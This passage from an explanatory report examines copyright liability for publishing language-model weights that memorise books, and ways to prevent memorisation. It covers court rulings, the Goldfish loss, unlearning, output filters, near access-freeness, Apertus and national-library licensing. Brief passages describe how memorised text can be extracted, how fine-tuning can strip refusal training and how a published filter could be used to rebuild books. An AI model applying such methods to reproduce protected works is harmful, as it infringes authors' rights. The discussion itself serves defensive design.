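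Conventus Law notes that the Munich court expects providers to prevent further infringements even though they can't easily remove training data from a model. OpenAI could filter its model's answers or retrain the model. The department could publish a corrected file but couldn't recall the old one.

American law is more favorable to the department on liability for a model's answers. The Supreme Court held in *Sony v. Universal* (1984) that selling video recorders did not make Sony liable for its customers' infringements, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), it held companies liable for encouraging people to infringe with their file-sharing software. In April 2025 a judge let newspapers pursue a claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. But in *Cox v. Sony Music* (March 2026), the Supreme Court limited such claims to defendants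 who induce infringement or provide a service tailored to it. Knowing that some users will infringe is no longer enough. The publisher of a general model should be safe under that rule if it does not advertise the model for copying books, but the rule does not protect it against a claim that the weights themselves are a copy.

The **hosting company** is in nearly the same position as OpenAI, except that it didn't train the model. It runs the software, offers it to the public, perhaps for money, and can block an answer before the user sees it. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that providing outputs through a public interface can be communication to the public, and a website that returns several pages of the novel in response to a simple question is a clear example. Not having trained the model would be a poor excuse once the novelist had told the company about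 the pages. The company also can't use the department's licence to pass on the liability, because the novelist never agreed to it.

A repository that only stores a model's weights differs from a company that runs the model to generate text. In both Europe and the United States, services that store files for other people have some protection from damages if they remove infringing material once they learn of it. That protection is designed for uploaded files and doesn't fit text that a company's own system generates.

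If the hobbyist trains the model on cookery books and reposts all the weights, she also passes on the memorised pages, even if she has never heard of the novel. Further training can make memorised text easier to extract, as Liu and colleagues found with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, so her version may produce pages that the department's version rarely did. An answer that appears only because of her changes is more her doing than the department's, so she can't defend herself by saying that the text was already in the model.

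Her intention matters too. If she tunes the model to recite novels and posts it under a name that makes this obvious, a copyright holder has a much stronger case against her than against the department under both *Wullems* and *Grokster*. If she publishes only a small adapter, the pages may still be in the department's file. Her adapter then resembles the second of two files that produce the novel only when combined.

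When the student runs the model on her own computer, nobody else is operating it. She chooses the prompt and the settings, and the copy appears on her machine, so she is the most obvious person to have made it. European countries may allow people to make copies for private use, but the Court of Justice held in *ACI Adam* (2014) that this exception doesn't cover copies from unlawful sources. If the weights contain an unlawful copy of the novel, her private copy may also be unlawful. An American court would consider whether her copying was fair use.

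The novelist will probably never learn of a text that stays on a private laptop. A claim becomes a real risk if the student publishes the text. CMS warns that people who publish AI output without checking it may face claims for an injunction or damages. This holds even if the student believes that the story is new. Someone who has never read a book can usually defend herself by saying that she wrote her text independently, but the student's text came from a model trained on the novel. The student's ignorance may protect her from damages in Germany, where damages require intent or negligence. In the United States it can reduce the damages but doesn't excuse the infringement.

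## Choosing what to release and how

Developers who want to keep some control over a model after its release can publish less, or let people use the model without giving them the file.

### Four forms of release

| Form | What a recipient can recover | What the publisher can still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Derived data only | Whatever the file reveals, alone or combined with other public data | Only later versions |
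| Hosted access | Passages that get past the filters and query limits | The filters, the limits and the model itself |
| Weights for vetted researchers | Anything the model has memorised, by any method | Copies held by known people, if they cooperate |
| Open weights | Anything the model has memorised, by any method, including future ones | Only later versions |

Derived data are as hard to withdraw as open weights. Their advantage is that the publisher can check them thoroughly before release, because she knows which text each number came from.

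Hosted access can mean a chatbot, or a secure computer on which outside scholars run their own analyses. The HathiTrust Research Center offers the second kind and reviews results before they leave the system. A host can quickly tighten a filter or replace a model. But filters sometimes fail, and a court may hold the host responsible for the model's answers. The service also costs money for as long as it runs, and once it closes nobody can rerun the studies that relied on it.

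Releasing weights only to vetted researchers limits how many people have them, and those researchers can agree by contract to delete their copies on request. They can still do everything with the weights that the public could do with an open model. In EU law, making a work available requires a "public", meaning a fairly large and indeterminate number of people, so sending a model to twenty named scholars probably doesn't qualify. Each scholar still makes a copy, which needs permission or an exception. A single leak is also enough to make the weights public. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later.

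### Why nobody can recall published weights

Apertus is an open language model from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In its first year, people downloaded it more than four million times and made over a hundred derivatives, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). If the first version contained a protected passage, many of the derivatives, which go by other names, probably contain it too.

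The Swiss AI Initiative tries to replace old copies of its Apertus models instead of recalling them. In the model card for version 1.5, *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the developers give a contact for removal requests, promise new weights at least twice a year and advise users to update every six months. Users have to leave an email address before downloading, so the team could write to them about a problem. But nobody has to update, and the licence lets users pass the model on to people who haven't given an address.

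### What a court can order

An injunction can order the publisher to take the file down and not to post it again. American courts don't grant one automatically, even after finding infringement. In Germany a rightholder is normally entitled to one if the infringement is likely to recur. In both countries, the order doesn't bind people who already have the file, so the rightholder would have to find and sue them separately.

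In the United States, a rightholder who registered her book in time can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. If a model infringed the copyright in ten registered novels, the ordinary range would be $7,500 to $300,000. Non-profit universities and libraries don't have to pay statutory damages for copying that they reasonably believed was fair use. But this exception mentions only reproduction, so a novelist could argue that it doesn't cover distributing the weights.

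European courts usually award the rightholder's loss, the infringer's profit or what a licence would have cost. Few people have paid for licences to publish weights, so the cost of a licence is hard to estimate.

Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies. The New York Times asked for this in its complaint against OpenAI. In a 2021 privacy case, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models. Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy pirated book files, but not its models.

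Destroying a whole model because of one novel could be disproportionate, and disproportionality is a defence in the EU. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the larger version of its model took about six million GPU hours. Instead of ordering destruction, a court might let the developer remove the protected passage or pay for a licence. If the weights had been released openly, the order would reach only the publisher's own copies.

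### Removing duplicates

Since so little can be corrected after release, prevention during training matters more. The simplest step is to remove repeated text. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about a thousand times as often as a sequence with one.

Removing exact duplicates takes little computation and avoids training on the same text twice. Near-duplicates are harder to find because two editions of a novel may differ in spelling and page headers, and reviews may quote the same paragraph with different cuts.

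### The Goldfish loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model gave the correct token a low probability. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, leave some tokens out of this calculation. For the harbour sentence, the method works like this:

1. The model reads the whole sentence and calculates a probability for every token, as in ordinary training.
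2. For each token, a hash function turns the tokens just before it (13 in their main design) into a number between 0 and 1. The number looks random but is always the same for the same tokens.
3. If the number is below 1/*k*, the software drops the token from the loss. With *k* = 4, it drops about one in four, say "wound", "and" and "forgot".
4. The software adjusts the weights to predict the remaining tokens better. It never rewards the model for predicting "wound" after "the harbour master".
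5. When someone later prompts the model with "The harbour master", it has to guess the next word from its general knowledge of English. It may choose "checked" and continue with a different story.

The formula is the ordinary loss with one extra factor:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ *G*<sub>*i*</sub> log *P*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | all earlier tokens)

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the token at position *i*, *G*<sub>*i*</sub> is 0 for a dropped token and 1 otherwise, and *N* is the number of remaining tokens. The dropped tokens still serve as context for later ones, so the model learns from complete sentences.

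The hash matters because the same passage can appear more than once during training. If the software dropped tokens at random, it would drop different ones each time the passage came up, and the model would eventually learn them all.

In an example from Hans and colleagues, a model that predicts every token of a memorised passage with a probability of 0.999 reproduces 256 tokens exactly 77% of the time. If it did not learn one token in three and guesses those correctly with a probability of 0.95, the rate falls to about 1%. For 16 tokens, roughly the length of the extracts in *Infopaq*, the rate falls only from 98% to 75%.

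That comparison is too pessimistic for original prose. A probability of 0.95 suits predictable stock phrases. If the model guesses each dropped token correctly only one time in five, it reproduces the 16 tokens about once in 5,400 attempts. The method therefore works best on unpredictable wording, which is also the wording copyright is most likely to protect.

### How well it works

In the harshest test, Hans and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. With ordinary training, it memorised 84 of them word for word. With the Goldfish loss and *k* = 4, it memorised none, although its output still shared longer strings of words with the articles than the output of a model not trained on them.

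The main drawback is extra training. With *k* = 4, the model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion, a third more than usual. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

*Democratizing AI* (2025) describes tests on much larger models, with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Dropping half the tokens reduced exact recall to about the level for text not used for training in the experiment. Recall still rose slightly in the largest model, probably because it had memorised some of the dropped tokens in its original training. Fine-tuning an existing model with the Goldfish loss therefore can't be relied on to remove text the model has already memorised.

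The Apertus team dropped only about 2% of tokens. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) had tested this rate on smaller models. After 128 repetitions of the test passages, an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for overlap with most of them, whereas the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4. To test Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from Project Gutenberg books in its training data up to 128 times. Average overlap stayed at 0.18 to 0.19, about the same as for passages the model had never seen.

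These results are impressive, but at a drop rate of 2%, more than a third of fifty-token passages contain no dropped token, so the method can't guarantee that a model won't learn a sentence. Hans and colleagues also found that an aggressive search for probable continuations recovered more text from models trained with fewer dropped tokens, and anyone can run such a search on open weights.

The failures in Apertus involved famous texts. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, all from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and Keats's poems. These works also appear many times on the web, with different line breaks or spacing. Even a small difference in formatting changes the hash, so the software drops different tokens from each copy and the model eventually learns the whole passage. Hans and colleagues had warned about this and suggested standardising the text before hashing.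 The method is equally weak for a bestseller that thousands of websites quote, and the author of such a book could sue.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training intended to make a finished model forget particular texts. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft reported in 2023 that about one GPU hour of it had largely stopped a Llama 2 model from recalling the *Harry Potter* books. Retraining the model would take far more computing time.

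However, the forgetting may be superficial. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods in 2024. With the methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities, models still retained an average of 21% of the material they were meant to forget. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, which people who download open weights often do to run models on smaller computers.

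Hans and colleagues recommend preventing memorisation during training and using unlearning only for final corrections. That is good advice for open weights. Unlearning is less risky on a hosted service, because the operator controls the model's numerical precision and can add a filter.

### Public-domain, permitted and licensed text

A developer can also leave protected books out. The Apertus team used openly available data and applied opt-outs retroactively. If a website's robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, the team deleted that site's text from collections going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest.

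The team checked the one million largest English domains and the one million largest non-English domains, and treated a site as usable if it couldn't retrieve the site's robots.txt file. The file also records the wishes of the website's owner, who may not own the text. If a fan posts a chapter of a novel on a site without an opt-out, the filter keeps the chapter.

It is hard to say how much such restrictions reduce performance. The first version of the larger Apertus chatbot averaged 54.4 on coding and mathematics tests, against 74.3 for a Llama model of the same size. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built on Apertus, told Swissinfo that giving up some data has consequences for performance. But Apertus and the Llama model also differ in training methods and computing budget, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the effect of the missing text.

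Training on licensed text avoids the legal problem if the licence covers publication of the weights. A licence only to train would not permit the publisher to distribute any passages the model memorised.

### Filters stay behind

An output filter compares generated text with a list of protected works and blocks matches. One version uses a Bloom filter, a compact table used to check whether a sequence of words occurred in the training data without storing the words. Hans and colleagues note that it can miss near-duplicates.

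The output filter is separate software, so people who download the weights can run them without it. Training a model to refuse requests for books puts the safeguard in the weights, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that further training can remove it. They therefore applied their data filters before training, and they leave protection against deliberate misuse to whoever deploys the model. Apertus 1.5 comes without an output filter.

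Publishing the filter could even make things worse, because people could use it, like a table of n-grams, to reconstruct the books it was meant to protect. Suppose it recognises every ten-word sequence in 10,000 novels. Someone who knows nine consecutive words of a novel can test each word in the dictionary as the tenth, keep the matches and repeat the process for the next word.

### Near access-freeness

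The methods described so far offer no guarantees. Vyas, Kakade and Barak propose a mathematical guarantee, near access-freeness, in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). They model it on the requirements of access and substantial similarity in American copyright law.

For each protected work *C*, they imagine a "safe" model trained without any access to *C*. The real model, *p*, is *k*-near access-free for a prompt *x* if its output differs from the safe model's by no more than *k*, for every protected work. With the strictest measure of difference, this means that for every possible output *y*:

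*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2<sup>*k*</sup> × safe<sub>*C*</sub>(*y* | *x*)

Suppose a model that had never seen the harbour novel would produce a certain page with a probability of 10<sup>-20</sup>. If *k* is 10, the real model can produce that page with a probability of at most about 10<sup>-17</sup>. A small *k* therefore means the real model is very unlikely to produce a long copy that would almost never arise by chance.

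One way to build such a model is to divide the training data into two halves, with each work in only one, and train a model on each half. The software then combines their predictions so that an output is probable only if both models assign it a high probability. Only one model is trained on the harbour novel, so the other prevents the novel's distinctive sentences from appearing. This fails for a book that websites quote widely, unless the developer puts every quotation in the same half as the book.

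The guarantee also has little value for open weights, because the recipient gets both models and can run the one trained on the novel without the other.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying. The guarantee applies to each prompt separately, so a user can ask for a passage from a novel one token at a time, adding each answer to her next prompt. If the safe model would give each correct token a probability of 0.1, the real model can give it a probability of 1 and still keep *k* below 4 for every prompt, and after fifty prompts she has fifty tokens of the passage. According to the paper, even a single prompt can defeat the guarantee if it draws on a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

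The definition also differs from the law because it limits the probability of outputs, while the Munich court found infringement in the weights themselves. It doesn't distinguish lawful quotation from infringement, and no court has said which value of *k* would be acceptable. A low *k* could be useful evidence that a hosted model rarely copies, but it can't show that publishing the weights is lawful.

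### Apertus and Swiss law

When Apertus launched, its team said it had developed the model with "due consideration" to Swiss copyright law and the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act (Swisscom, 2025). *Das Training von KI-Sprachmodellen mit fremden Inhalten und Daten aus rechtlicher Sicht* (Rosenthal and Veraldi, 2025) gives the legal reasoning. The Apertus report cites it and lists both lawyers as advisers. *Part 26* (2025), a summary by their law firm, VISCHER, makes three arguments.

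Rosenthal and Veraldi first argue that training isn't a use of a work in the legal sense, because copyright covers only uses that let people enjoy the work. They compare the weights to a soup of tokens from countless texts. If a prompt makes a memorised text reappear, they see this as a new creation and not as retrieval. This is the weakest part of their case, since the extraction of *Harry Potter* shows that weights can preserve a book's sentences. Rosenthal is more cautious in slides for Lib4RI, a Swiss research library, which describe training as permissible in principle provided the works don't appear in the output.

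The second argument is stronger. Article 24d of the Swiss Copyright Act allows copying for scientific research, including commercial research, and has no opt-out. But it doesn't mention publication, so it supports the training better than the release.

The third basis is that people who put texts online without restrictions implicitly consent to training. Rosenthal and Veraldi themselves consider it the weakest, since rightholders can simply object.

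According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *FAQ AI and copyrights*, it is still debated whether copyright covers training. The Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property's *Copyright issues relating to the training and use of artificial intelligence* describes a motion in the Swiss parliament that would require licences for training.

The Apertus team did more than its advisers thought Swiss law required. It respected opt-outs that Swiss law doesn't recognise and tried to prevent memorisation that the advisers considered lawful. This makes sense because people also download the model in other countries, such as Germany, where the law may be stricter.

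### The national libraries of Norway and Sweden

Norway paid for permission to use protected texts. The government asked the National Library of Norway to develop language models and to negotiate with rightholders so that publishing the models would respect copyright, according to the library's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026). Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) is a contract between the library and Kopinor, a Norwegian collecting society acting on behalf of organisations of authors, publishers, journalists and photographers. The library is paying 45 million kroner (roughly €4 million) for the newspapers, according to *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026) from Mediebedriftene, the Norwegian media companies' association.

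The library had good reason to want a licence. A Norwegian bill would introduce a mining exception for research, but in its submission, *Høringsinnspill Prop. 41 LS*, the photographers' association Norges Fotografforbund welcomes the ministry's clarification that the exception doesn't cover making the material available to the public.

The National Library of Norway launched the models on 10 August 2026. They were the first to use protected Norwegian newspaper text in both basic training and fine-tuning, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. Anyone may use them, including companies, but the licence unusually forbids users from intentionally recreating the training material or offering services whose main purpose is to replace access to the licensed newspapers. The library accepts that these conditions mean the models aren't open source in the usual sense.

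Such conditions give the library a claim against a user who breaks them, but they don't make extraction any harder. The payment matters more, because it is meant to make publication lawful even if the models have memorised some articles. But a public licensing scheme is clearly vulnerable to the next budget. In *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (October 2026), Kopinor, which has an interest in further payments, accused the government of abruptly stopping the project.

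Sweden's National Library releases its models on the grounds that they don't contain the protected texts. It has trained models on its collections since at least 2020, when *Playing with Words at the National Library of Sweden* (2020) described a Swedish version of BERT trained partly on the newspaper archive. People have downloaded the library's models more than six million times. *Strengthening Swedish AI* (2026), published by CENL, the association of European national libraries, states that the models "do not store or reproduce copyrighted texts" and learn linguistic structures instead.

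The claim is plausible for an encoder like the Swedish BERT, because researchers have recovered little text from encoders, but it isn't true of language models in general. The CENL article doesn't cite any extraction tests. If the library publishes large generative models, it will need to test each one before repeating the claim.

### Duties under the AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must:

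- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. They aren't exempt from the copyright policy or the summary. Training the larger version of Apertus took an estimated 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, which is below that threshold. A publisher could lose the exemption if its licence restricts how people use the model, as the Norwegian one does.

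The summary follows a template from the European Commission. It covers the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains but doesn't list individual books, so a novelist may not be able to tell whether a developer used her work.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble says that anyone who offers a model in the EU should have the copyright policy, wherever the training took place. VISCHER argues that a developer who trains outside the EU can't breach the copyright duty, because EU copyright law doesn't apply there. Relying on that view would be risky, because courts use the preamble to interpret the articles, even though it isn't binding.

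Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. In its copyright chapter, they commit to:

- adopting a copyright policy and assigning responsibility for it;
- not breaking technical protection when crawling, and avoiding notorious piracy sites;
- respecting robots.txt and other machine-readable opt-outs;
- reducing the risk of infringing output;
- naming a contact for rightholders and dealing with their complaints.

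For open weights, the fourth commitment calls for measures that work during training. The Suno judgment made clear that meeting these duties doesn't excuse copyright infringement.

Small projects may fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than about 10<sup>23</sup> calculations. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model for one pass over 10,000 novels takes about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup>, less than a thousandth of that.

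### A university with 10,000 novels

Suppose a European university has bought and scanned 10,000 novels still in copyright, about a billion words. It has lawful access and may mine them for research. Scholars elsewhere want to study the collection, and the university is considering publishing embeddings, an encoder or a generative model.

**Embeddings.** The university should test these first. It can do so before training anything, and a failure would expose all 10,000 novels at once. Token embeddings need no test, because the InvBERT experiments have already shown how easily outsiders can reverse them. (They would also take up about four terabytes, some 800 times as much as the novels.)

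The test should cover vectors for longer passages. The university could take 100 novels, make one vector per sentence, per page and per chapter, and try to recover the text with the best published methods, including a decoder trained on other fiction. It should publish only vectors for passages well above the length at which these methods stop recovering recognisable sentences. One vector per chapter will probably pass. A sample of 100 is reasonable because the encoder processes every novel in much the same way.

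A public encoder may be good enough, in which case the university has no new encoder to release. If it trains its own, it should compare the encoder's predictions of hidden words with those of the original version, then repeat the embedding tests before publishing both the encoder and the vectors. Scholars would need the encoder to embed other novels and compare them with the collection.

A billion words are too few to train a capable generative model from scratch, so the university would fine-tune an existing one. Before fine-tuning, it should check which of the 10,000 novels that model has already memorised. Otherwise it might publish passages the model memorised in its original training, or wrongly attribute them to the fine-tuning.

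It should then remove duplicate editions, train on the novels as few times as possible and use the Goldfish loss with *k* = 4. The extra compute for processing a third more tokens is trivial at this scale.

Testing a sample of the novels isn't enough, because models memorise some novels and not others. If no passage can be recovered from any of 100 randomly chosen novels, up to about 3% of the 10,000 in the collection, or 300 novels, could still contain a recoverable passage at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if each novel had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing one, the chance that at least one novel in the collection did would be 63%.

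The university therefore has to test every novel. At three hours per book, the rate in the largest study so far, this would take one processor about three and a half years. Testing one passage every 1,000 characters instead of every ten would reduce that to less than two weeks. The university could then more closely examine the most famous novels and any with suspicious results.

If the tests go well, the chapter embeddings and the encoder are good candidates for open release. The generative model should start as a hosted service for scholars, so that the university can fix whatever its own tests missed. The university can consider releasing the weights openly later, once outside researchers have tried and failed to extract text.

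If a novel fails, retraining the model without it is a better remedy than unlearning. One pass through the collection would take a modern processor about two days, so it is practical for the university to start again from the original model. This won't help if the original model had already memorised the book, in which case the university would have to choose a different starting model, get the author's permission or keep the weights to itself.
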